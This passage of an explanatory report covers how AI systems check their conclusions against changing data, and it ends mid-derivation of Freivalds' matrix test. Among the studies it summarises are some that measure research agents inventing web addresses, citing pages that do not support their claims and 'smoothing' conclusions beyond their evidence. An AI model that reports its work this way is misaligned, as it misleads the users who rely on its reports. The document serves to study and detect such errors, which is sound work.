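# AI systems that check their own conclusions against changing data, and how many errors such checks catch

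## What a self-checking system is and what its checks can ask

A self-checking AI system tests its conclusions against the data they came from, and tests them again when that data changes. Most such systems today run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Self-checking aims to catch two kinds of error. A model may write a fluent summary of a table of hospital figures but include a number that the table does not support, or its summary may match the table at first and become wrong when someone corrects a cell.

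The *source* is the document, table or database from which the system drew a conclusion. A *claim* is one statement in the system's output that can be judged true or false on its own. The *generator* is the model or program that produces an answer. The *checker* accepts or rejects that answer, and can be a model, a program as simple as ten lines of code that add up a column, or a person such as an auditor.

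In 2023 Google released an early version, a button that made its chatbot Bard double-check its replies. Newton and Schiffer, in *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, tried it on the history of the band Radiohead. Bard searched the web for pages relevant to its sentences. It coloured some sentences green and linked them to a page, and it coloured one brown that credited the band with nine Brit Awards (it has won none). Comparing a reply with pages found afterwards is a looser check than comparing it with the data the reply came from. A more recent feature, in Microsoft's Researcher agent, splits the work between two models. One plans, retrieves and drafts, and the other reviews the draft before the final report, according to a March 2026 post on Microsoft's community site (gauravanand, 2026).

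In *self-verification*, the same model generates an answer and checks it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about medical images. After the model answers a question, the experimenters freeze the answer and give it back to the same model in a fresh context, along with the image and the question. The model then judges whether the answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The hope is that checking is easier than solving, as with an equation that may take several steps to solve but only a substitution to check. An image offers no such shortcut by default, and a model that misread it when answering may misread it again when checking.

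### An invented example: waits at four clinics

Suppose a health authority has introduced a new booking system at four clinics and keeps a table of the average wait at each, in days. The figures in this example are invented. The source contains only the clinic rows, from which the means in the last row are calculated.

| Clinic | Last year | This year, first version | This year, corrected version |
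|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 74 |
| D | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| *Mean* | *50* | *44* | *50* |

A system reads the first version and draws four conclusions:

1. The mean wait fell 12%.
2. Every clinic improved.
3. Clinic D's wait fell by 6 days.
4. The authority should extend the new booking system. (This rests on conclusions 1 and 2.)

Clinic C then reports that its figure of 50 should have been 74. This year's mean is now 50, the same as last year's, so conclusion 1 fails. Conclusion 2 also fails, because the wait at clinic C rose by 14 days. Conclusion 3 still holds, because neither of clinic D's figures changed.

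Conclusion 4 is different because it recommends extending the booking system rather than describing what the table shows. Here a checker can at most test whether the reason given for the recommendation still holds. That reason no longer holds, but nobody has shown that extending the system would be a bad idea, and three of the four clinics did improve.

### Three questions about one claim

People often call a claim "correct" without distinguishing three questions: whether it followed from the source as the system read it, whether it follows from the source as it stands now, and whether it is true. Before clinic C's correction arrived, conclusion 1 followed from the source in both senses but was false (assuming that the real wait had been 74 all along). After the correction, it still followed from the source as the system had read it, but it no longer followed from the current source, and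 it was still false.

A system can check whether a statement follows from the source as the system read it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely. A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that the system offers for it if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* read relative to a stated time. The statement must make sense by itself once the time is fixed. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" meets this condition, but "He was 25 years old" does not.

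The test allows for inference. In one example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim to check is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The claim is correct, but a reader must add the numbers and know that those three films make up the trilogy. Conclusion 1 also requires inference, because the number 12 appears nowhere in the table. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit support. A document explicitly supports a sentence when it contains an equivalent statement of everything in the sentence, and implicitly supports it when the sentence follows without such a statement. "Clinic D's wait is 44 days" has explicit support. Conclusions 1 to 3 have only implicit support, so a checker that looks for matching text will find nothing for them.

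Conclusion 2 also rests on an unstated assumption that the four rows cover every clinic. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems remember changing records, does not allow this kind of assumption. In its example, a traveller named Vera has three foreign trips on file, but the number of her trips abroad counts as unknown until a record states that the list of trips is complete.

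A claim can fail to follow from its source in two ways. The source may contradict it, as the first version of the table contradicts "clinic B got worse", or may not settle it, as with "waits fell because of the booking system". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases in its notation, which matters because an unsupported claim may still be true.

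A check can test whether a conclusion follows from its source as the source stands now. A citation can't show this, because it only records which version the conclusion came from. Conclusion 1 will always have come from the first version of the table, however much the table changes. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) therefore defines staleness as a relation between the content of a stored conclusion and the content of the current record.

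A stale conclusion is easy to miss when the system's copy of the data is fresh. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a shipping plan derived from version 3 of a requirement. A cancellation then produces version 4. Another agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, but ships the order anyway because the latest plan is still based on version 3. The paper distinguishes two properties. A system has *observation currency* if it holds the latest version of the source, and a conclusion has *derivation currency* if the system derived it from the latest version. Testing for both requires knowing which version the plan used, which version the system holds, and which version the data's owner has now. Neither property implies the other, since an agent can also inherit a plan derived from version 4 while its own copy of the requirement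 is still at version 3.

A lack of derivation currency is only a reason to recheck a conclusion, which may still hold. The system derived conclusion 3 from the first version of the clinic table, but the conclusion also follows from the corrected version. A change can also undo a conclusion without mentioning it. Vera's count of trips abroad drops from three to two when someone cancels a hotel in one city and books another in her home country, although the new record mentions only the hotel.

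**Being true.** The clinic corrected an error about the past, which means conclusion 1 had been false from the start. Vera's rebooking was a new event, so three was the right count until July. Nakayashiki's test cases include both kinds of change. Both make a stored conclusion stale, but only a correction shows that the conclusion was false when the system drew it.

Comparison with a source does not reach this question. Rashkin and colleagues are open about that: they take the source as a given reference and leave its quality to other methods. Valjakka and colleagues show how the two standards part company. Under the support standard, an answer is faulty if any claim in it lacks support from the reference text. Under the truth standard, it is faulty only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. In symbols, with $R$ for the reference and $c$ for a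 claim in the answer:

- support standard: faulty if, for some $c$, $R \not\models c$
- truth standard: faulty if, for some $c$, $R \models \neg c$, or $c$ is specific and untrue

The support and truth standards give the same result for a correct bare answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They give different results when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the clinic summary mentioned a real staff shortage at clinic C that was missing from the reference, that detail would be flagged under the support standard but not under the truth standard.

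*Orbit AI* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about company documents, notes that a response can also be faithful to its evidence and still incorrect, for instance when it says that evidence is missing for a question the documents do answer. Before the correction, conclusion 1 was fully supported but false, and rereading the table would not have exposed the error. A right decision can also rest on a bad basis. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, describes an agent that picks the expected action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver.

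### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong answer and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) writes $C = 1$ for a correct answer and $C = 0$ for a wrong one, which gives

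$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{accept} \mid C = 0), \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid C = 1).$$

This report keeps the plain names because "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. Jin and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepted, while Valjakka and colleagues use it for a good answer that the checker flagged.

A checker's false acceptance rate or false rejection rate can mislead when reported alone. Suppose that, after the correction, a checker tests whether each of the four conclusions still holds up against the current table. Conclusion 3 is right. Conclusions 1 and 2 are wrong, and conclusion 4 is also wrong if judged by its grounds. If the checker finds clinic C's 74 and rejects conclusion 2, but accepts the rest without recalculating the mean, it has accepted two of the three wrong conclusions. Its false acceptance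 rate is 67% and its false rejection rate is zero. A checker that rejects all four because the table has changed has a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 100%.

Both numbers also depend on which of the three questions is used to define an error. A checker that accepted conclusion 1 based on the first version of the table was right that the table supported it, but its verdict is a false acceptance when scored against the real waits.

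### The procedure from start to finish

Checking begins with splitting the output into claims. The clinic system might have written, "Waits are down 12% since the new booking system came in, with every clinic improving and clinic D cutting 6 days, so the system should be extended." Rejecting the whole sentence because one claim is wrong would also reject clinic D's figure, even if that figure is right. Each claim therefore needs its own entry, worded so that it can be understood alone, such as "The mean of the average waits at clinics A to D was 12% lower this year than last year." Splitting also exposes implied claims, such as the suggestion in "since" that the booking system caused the fall. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such entries in automated research. An entry holds the claim's text,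 references to its evidence and, where possible, the exact field and value that the system used.

The system then checks each conclusion against its source. If the source is prose, this is usually a *support check*, which tests whether the cited source, as written, backs the claim. If the source is data, it can be a *recomputation*, which derives the result again instead of judging it by reading. Conclusion 3 takes one subtraction, conclusion 2 takes four comparisons, and conclusion 1 takes two means and a percentage. For conclusion 4, the checker confirms that 1 and 2 have passed, but a person, or a rule that a person wrote, decides whether they justify extending the system. Yin and colleagues allow four verdicts: supported, unsupported, contradicted, and in need of human review. In their worked example, an agent reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy. The checker pulls the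 figure from the experiment log, finds a mismatch, and stores both values with the verdict "unsupported". The generator's assurance does not count as evidence. Salas applies the same rule to tasks, so an agent's statement that it has finished has to be verified.

The system then stores a *dependency record* for each claim, listing the exact source versions and earlier claims that the claim rests on. Conclusions 1 and 2 rest on all eight cells of the first version, conclusion 3 on clinic D's two cells, and conclusion 4 on conclusions 1 and 2. The verdict also needs a record of what it rests on. *Colombo* (2026), an automated research system, keeps each review verdict attached to the versions and dependencies that the reviewer examined, so approval of an old version does not carry over unnoticed to a new one.

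A system detects a change by comparing the versions in its records with the versions the data's owner holds now. It can do this whenever the owner announces an update, or just before acting on a conclusion. When clinic C's cell changes, the system can use its records to trace the change directly to conclusions 1 and 2, and through them to conclusion 4, but not to conclusion 3. If the system had recorded only "the table" as its source, all four conclusions would be in doubt.

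The affected claims may still be true, so the system sends them back to the checker. If clinic C had corrected its figure to 52 instead of 74, conclusion 2 would still hold, because 52 is below 60, but the fall in the mean would have shrunk from 12% to 11%. With 74, the recomputed fall is zero and both claims fail. A system without dependency records can still get this right by checking everything again. This takes more work, but Salas treats it as the safe fallback.

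The last step is to withdraw or revise. *Withdrawal* suspends a conclusion or planned action that has lost its support and leaves the others in place. Here the system suspends the recommendation and leaves clinic D's 6-day figure in place. It can replace conclusion 1 with "the mean wait did not change" and conclusion 2 with "three of the four clinics improved, and clinic C's wait rose by 14 days". The old versions should stay on file, since someone may already have quoted the 12% in a budget request and will need to find out what replaced it. The project behind *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) keeps its claims in a ledger with permanent identifiers. An entry that turns out wrong stays in the ledger, marked "superseded", with a pointer to its replacement. Of the 310 entries, 24 carry that mark. Replacement claims have their own dependency records and go through the checker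 before anyone relies on them.

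## Checking a written claim against the text it cites

A support check has five steps. The checker splits the text into individual claims, rewords each one so that it makes sense alone, confirms that the cited page exists, finds the relevant passage, and judges whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. A mistake at any step can change the verdict.

Suppose the clinic system writes, "At clinic D the average wait fell by 6 days, and fewer patients now miss their appointments", and cites a note from the health authority. The note (also invented) has three relevant sentences, the last of them in an appendix:

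- The average wait at clinic D fell from 50 days to 44.
- Across the four clinics, patients missed fewer appointments than last year.
- At clinic D, missed appointments rose from 30 a month to 34.

The note supports the claim about waits and contradicts the claim about missed appointments. A checker may miss this, depending on how it carries out the steps.

| What the checker does | Claim about waits | Claim about missed appointments |
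|---|---|---|
| Judges the sentence whole | rejected | rejected |
| Splits it, but leaves "at clinic D" out of the second claim | supported | supported |
| Splits it and restores "at clinic D", but skips the appendix | supported | not addressed |
| Splits it, restores "at clinic D" and reads the whole note | supported | contradicted |
| Follows a dead link | unchecked | unchecked |

### Splitting and rewording

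The score depends on how the checker splits a sentence into claims. If the checker judges this sentence whole, the note does not support it. If the checker splits it into two claims, the note supports one of them. If the checker also counts "clinic D records its average wait" as a claim, the note supports two of three. A system's share of supported claims can therefore rise without any change in what it writes.

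In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use ordinary code to read a report's formatting marks, extract its citations and split its text into sentences, leaving compound sentences whole. When a citation closes a passage, the code also applies it to every earlier sentence there that has no citation of its own. Writers often cite this way, but if a writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the earlier ones may unfairly fail the check.

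The checker then has to restore any words that the split removed from a claim. In the clinic sentence, "at clinic D" comes first and applies to both claims. Without it, the second claim becomes "fewer patients now miss their appointments", which the note's sentence about all four clinics supports. The claim also needs a date for "now" and a period to compare it with. But a checker can add too much. If it adds "because of the new booking system", it will reject the claim for something the writer never asserted.

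### Confirming that the page exists

Language models sometimes cite web addresses that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a program that needs no language model. The program requests each address and, if the request fails, looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. A saved copy means the page once existed. If there is none, the program counts the address as invented.

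The test covered answers from ten systems to 100 research questions. Some were research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the web addresses cited failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% looked invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest of both rates and cited the most addresses, about 113 per question. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% failed but only 3.5% looked invented, so most of its dead links had once worked. A fresher search index would remove dead pages but would not stop a model from making up addresses.

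The archive has gaps, and the test counts a vanished page as invented if nobody saved a copy. This error raises the rates, so it is safer to read them as estimates than as lower bounds, the term Rao and colleagues use.

Three models were then given the test as a tool so they could replace their own bad citations while answering 435 questions. The share of failing addresses dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true gain is uncertain, partly because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were probably invented, which doesn't fit with a failure rate of 0.6%. In addition, the tool left 10% to 20% of addresses unclassified, often because a site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing the addresses that the tool had flagged.

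### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

A cited page can exist and cover the right topic without backing the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested for this by having 14 models search the web and write cited reports. The questions came from a pool of 130, but the published success rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered about 30. Each pair of sentence and citation received three scores. The link score records whether the page loads, the relevance score whether it is on the same topic as the sentence, and the factual support score whether it backs the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judges relevance and factual support, and the researchers calibrated the factual support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

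| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right topic has therefore learned little about the claims. The sentences outside GPT-5.4's 47.7% were not necessarily false, because the judge gives zero to a fact that is missing from the page or uncertain, as well as to one that the page contradicts. The code also keeps compound sentences whole, so a sentence with one unsupported half gets zero even if the other half is supported.

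Citations supported their claims less well when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, which makes a model more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. Their rule for closing citations may also explain part of the drop, if longer reports leave more sentences uncited before each citation.

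### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Many research systems pass information through several agents. In a typical design, searchers summarise web pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Checking the report can show that a cited source doesn't support a claim, but not which agent introduced the error.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace the failure by comparing each agent's output only with what that agent received. A language model extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports a given sentence, and tests whether those passages fully support it. It repeats the test without the passages that lack a citation, and then with only the passages whose citations appear on the sentence itself. The test at which support disappears identifies the mistake. For the claim about clinic D's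 wait, the four types would look like this:

- *Hallucination:* the agent writes that the wait fell by 8 days, when its input has 6.
- *Reliance on uncited input:* the input gives the 6-day fall without a citation, and the agent uses it anyway.
- *Uncited output:* the input cites the authority's note, and the agent drops the citation.
- *Insufficient citations:* the agent combines facts from two documents and cites one.

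Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems on 20 questions, sampling up to ten sentences per agent for each question. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71% of the researcher's sentences contained a mistake, as did 62% of the searcher's summaries, which cover all the pages found for a query. Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. In another system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries contained one.

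AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sentences, a lower rate than the researcher agent's. It still introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, because much of what the other agents write never reaches them. Most of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations rather than content. Hirsch and colleagues told it to avoid uncited information and gave it raw snippets from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. With these two changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

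The model that classified the mistakes agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. That is enough agreement to trust a gap as wide as 71% versus 31%, but not a gap of a few percentage points.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A report can overstate its conclusion even when every citation is accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*. A smoothed claim combines several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support part of it, into a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. In one case, an agent researched how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it learned before. The agent's report recommended that protection for older knowledge be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources included evidence that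 freezing works.

A check of one claim against one passage would probably miss this, so Singha Roy and colleagues search all the documents that a report cites. They do not search documents that the report leaves out. One agent collects evidence that supports each conclusion, and another collects evidence that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the findings by the aspect of the claim they concern, so that evidence on the same aspect can be compared. A judge model then scores the claim from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. A score of 3 or more counts as material.

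They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. Gemini Deep Research did worst, with material smoothing in 85% to 93% of its conclusions, depending on the question set. The range was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, and 23% to 32% for two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. These shares may be too high. When two people scored 73 of the claims, one of them confirmed only 62% of the judge's material cases. The two scorers also disagreed with each other about as often as the judge disagreed with that scorer, so part of the problem is that there is no clear line for when a claim is "too strong".

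One likely cause is that agents seldom read what they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leave little room for a study's qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving the models the full text of the cited documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence. With web search alone, 29% of Luna's conclusions and 61% of Sonnet 5's showed material smoothing. The instructions lowered these shares to 26% and 44%, and the full documents lowered them to 23% and 51%. Both together lowered them to 12% and 25%, so the instructions helped more when the models also had the full documents.

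### Checking only the most prominent condition

A claim often sets several conditions, and a checker may test only those easiest to find in the source. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, give the example of a cancer trial that admits only Japanese women with a certain type of tumour larger than 2 cm. The claim to check is that women with such tumours can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A checker that confirms only the tumour type and size will wrongly accept it.

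Suppose that a claim sets conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, that $c^*$ is the most prominent of them, and that $E$ is the evidence. A full check and the shortcut then follow different rules:

- full check: accept if, for every $c_i$, some part $S_i \subseteq E$ gives $S_i \models c_i$
- shortcut: accept if some single piece $e \in E$ gives $e \models c^*$

Most tests of checkers can't tell the two apart. Their wrong claims usually come from changing one obvious element, such as a number, and both rules reject those. Liu and colleagues therefore built wrong claims whose prominent condition holds and whose flaw lies elsewhere. GPT-5-mini wrote 685 of them from trial reports, scientific tables and charts, and one of the researchers kept the 583 that were clearly wrong. The results for trial reports, converted into this report's error rates, include these:

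| Checker | False acceptance rate, obvious flaw | False acceptance rate, hidden flaw | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| o4-mini | 8.9% | 23.2% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% | 26.1% | 13.9% |

All eight commercial models accepted more of the claims with hidden flaws, on every kind of source. For tables, some of the differences were only 2 or 3 percentage points, within Liu and colleagues' margin of error. For charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 13% to 39%. The checkers that handled hidden flaws best also tended to reject more correct claims, so some of their advantage may come from rejecting more claims of every kind.

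Splitting a claim into parts lists every condition to check, but it helps only if the checker can judge each one. Liu and colleagues tested splitting with Gemini 3.0 Flash under a strict rule, which requires support for every part of a claim, and a lenient rule, which accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts some part. Splitting made the strict rule stricter and the lenient rule more lenient. Even the strict rule with splitting caught hidden flaws less often than the model normally catches obvious ones, and it rejected more correct claims.

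Models have more trouble connecting the relevant passages than finding them. When the researchers gave the models the relevant facts one by one, accuracy did not consistently improve, but it rose when they also explained how the facts fit together. In the clinic example, a checker might have both the sentence about all four clinics and the appendix figure for clinic D, and still miss that an overall fall can hide a rise at one clinic.

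### Partial evidence and requirements nobody set

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two further mistakes. A rubric is a single requirement for a piece of work, such as that a report mention a certain result, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. The judge must determine whether a long text contains everything a short statement requires, which is similar to checking a claim against a source.

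Peng and colleagues collected 2,458 such decisions with human labels, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on logs of AI agents writing code. Among the errors of leading models, they found judges that treated a requirement as fully met on partial evidence. In one case, an assistant had to keep its instructions hidden. It refused to hand over a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused. Other judges added requirements, such as a particular wording. A support check can fail in the same ways. A checker makes the first mistake if it accepts the claim that missed appointments fell at clinic D because they fell across all four clinics combined. It makes the second if it rejects the 6-day fall because the number 6 doesn't appear in the note.

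The overall scores were nevertheless high. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which in the terms used here is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{false acceptance rate} + \text{false rejection rate}),$$

averaged over categories of rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7% on research reports, level with the human annotators' average of 94.5% against the final labels. On coding logs, which are about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 led with 89.4%, against 90.5% for people. These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers had removed ambiguous rubrics and those that combined several independent conditions. A claim taken straight from a report has had no such preparation.

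Telling the judge to be strict did not reliably help. On a sample of the coding logs, a strict instruction raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. An instruction that helps one judge may harm another, partly because judges make different mistakes. Putting several rubrics into one request saves money, but on coding logs every tested model lost accuracy once a request held four or five rubrics. On research reports the effect was small, and accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

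### Where a language model is needed

Ordinary code can extract citations, request pages, look up archived copies and test whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. It gives the same answer each time, and when it fails, an engineer can find the line that failed. Code can also check part of a model's work. Hirsch and colleagues have a model choose the supporting passages, then use an automatic check to confirm that each one appears verbatim in the input. If a passage doesn't appear, the model has to try again. This prevents the model from using invented passages as evidence, but it can still misread the real ones.

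The remaining steps depend on meaning. Code that splits text at full stops can't detect that "at clinic D" applies to both halves of a sentence, and a search for matching words can't detect whether a paraphrase preserves a condition. People can make both judgments, but a research agent that cites a hundred pages per question produces more than anyone will read. Language models can handle that volume, and the best of them match trained annotators on clear, single requirements.

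However, when these models err, they tend to accept a claim because its obvious part checks out. A hurried reader would pass the same claims, so the check helps least where the reader most needs it. Changing the instructions can shift verdicts considerably, but stricter instructions may only replace false acceptances with false rejections. The evidence is also partly circular, because the studies by Onweller, Hirsch and Singha Roy, each with colleagues, all used language models to measure how well other language models cite. The model that judged smoothing gave exactly the same score as a human annotator on only 56% of claims. The circularity is worse when the model judging an answer also wrote it.

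The case for using a model is therefore strong when a single passage settles the claim, but weak when the verdict depends on combining several passages. Either way, the system can require the model to return the passage with its verdict, use code to confirm that the passage appears in the cited text, and keep "unchecked" as a separate verdict from "supported". A person who sees clinic D's appendix figure beside the claim about missed appointments can then check the claim without reading the whole note.

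## Recomputing numbers and results from the data

When the source is data, a checker can recompute the result instead of running a support check. It can use three procedures, which find different errors: rerunning the original code, reaching the result by a different method, and testing a property that the right answer must have.

Suppose the program that averages the clinics' waits has a bug that makes it stop one row early and leave out clinic D. The bug doesn't change the result for the first version of the table, because clinic D's waits of 50 and 44 days happen to equal the means for the two years. The program still reports a fall of 12%. After clinic C's correction, the program averages 36, 46 and 74 and reports a mean of 52 days, a rise of 4%. The correct mean is 50 days, the same as last year.

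| Error in the reported mean | Run the same code on the current table | Average the four clinics' changes | Test that distances from the mean add up to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone typed 55 instead of 50 | found | found | found |
| The summary still gives 44, from the first version | found | found | found |
| The program leaves out clinic D and gives 52 | missed | found | found |
| Clinic C's figure of 74 is itself wrong | missed | missed | missed |

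In the first two rows, the program has no bug.

### Running the same code again

A rerun needs the code, the data and the settings, including the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Rerunning the code only on the current data can't distinguish a typing mistake from an old value, so it helps to run it on the version in the dependency record too. If the recorded version does not give the stated figure, someone copied the figure wrongly, or the code or settings have changed since. If the recorded version gives the stated figure but the current version gives another, the stated figure is out of date.

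Neither rerun reveals the bug. The faulty program gives 52 on the corrected table every time, so the matching results show only that the program is consistent.

Outsiders often lack what they need to rerun AI systems that do research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 such systems had made public. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The share of runs that would reproduce could be even lower, since a published seed does not guarantee a matching result. Nine of the systems work in a closed loop, feeding results back into their own next steps. Ding and colleagues classify seven of those loops as mechanical re-runs, which would carry a bug like the one above from one round to the next.

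### Another route, or a known property

Another way to check the clinic result is to average the clinics' changes (−4, −4, +14 and −6 days). They sum to zero, so the mean can't have risen by 2 days. This check works only if the second calculation doesn't share the first one's fault. If it reads the table with the same faulty loop, it omits the −6 and also gets a rise of 2 days. Writing the second program separately reduces this risk but does not remove it, because independently written programs sometimes fail on the same cases.

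A property test checks an answer without a second answer to compare it with. One such test is that the mean must lie between the lowest and highest values, but this is weak because the incorrect 52 and the outdated 44 both lie between 36 and 74. A stronger test is that the distances from the mean must add up to zero. Only the true mean passes, so no other test is needed. For a claimed mean of 52, the distances are −16, −6, +22 and −8, which add up to −8, so the checker rejects it.

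Other results must be checked for several properties. A sorted list must be in order, but an empty list is also in order, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains exactly the items in the input. If a wrong answer has all the chosen properties, a program can return it and still pass the test.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $f$ be the function that a program $P$ is supposed to compute, and $x$ the input of interest. A program checker $C$ receives $x$ and a number $k$ that sets how sure it must be. It can make random choices and run $P$ on any inputs it likes. For every program $P$ that always halts, it must meet two conditions:

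- if $P(y) = f(y)$ for every input $y$, then $C$ accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$
- if $P(x) \neq f(x)$, then $C$ rejects with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$

The probabilities come from the checker's own random choices, so the guarantee holds even for the hardest input and the worst program. If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on some other input, the definition lets $C$ either accept or reject. A rejection therefore means that the program has a bug somewhere, but its answer on $x$ may still be right. Blum and Kannan also want the checker to need much less time than the program, not counting the time $P$ takes when the checker calls it. A checker that fast can't simply repeat the program's work, so it is less likely to repeat the program's bugs.

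A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, compares program checkers with two older methods. Proving a whole program correct is hard, and testing it on sample inputs gives no mathematical guarantee. A program checker does give one, but only for the output it has just checked.

A checker can test a program's answer by running the same program again. In one of Blum and Kannan's examples, the program compares two networks. Suppose two maps show which clinics refer patients to each other, with the names removed, and the program must decide whether the maps have the same structure. If it answers yes, the checker runs it again several times to work out which clinic on one map corresponds to which on the other, then compares the maps link by link.

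If the program answers no, the checker has no such matching to inspect, so it tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, shuffles that map's clinics, and asks the program whether the shuffled map has the same structure as the first map. If the two maps differ in structure, a correct program answers yes when the coin picked the first map and no when it picked the second. If they have the same structure, the shuffled map is equally likely to have come from either one, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time. A wrong "no" therefore passes $k$ of these tests with probability $2^{-k}$.

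### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Many statistical programs multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such a product. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix},$$

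where $C$ is the claimed product of $A$ and $B$. Its last entry is wrong, since $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 8 = 50$.

The checker picks a vector $r$ of random zeros and ones. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ multiplied by $r$. If $C$ is the true product, the two must be equal. With $r = (1,1)$:

$$Br = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(Br) = \begin{pmatrix} 41 \\ 93 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Cr = \begin{pmatrix} 41 \\ 94 \end{pmatrix}.$$

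The second entries differ, which exposes the error. With $r = (1,0)$, both sides equal $(19, 43)$ and the checker misses the error, because this vector multiplies the second column, where the error is, by zero. Of the four possible vectors, only $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ expose the error.

The chance of a miss is never more than one half, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong. To see why, let $D = AB - C$. If the claimed product is wrong, $D$ has some non-zero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is

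$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij} r_j + s,$$

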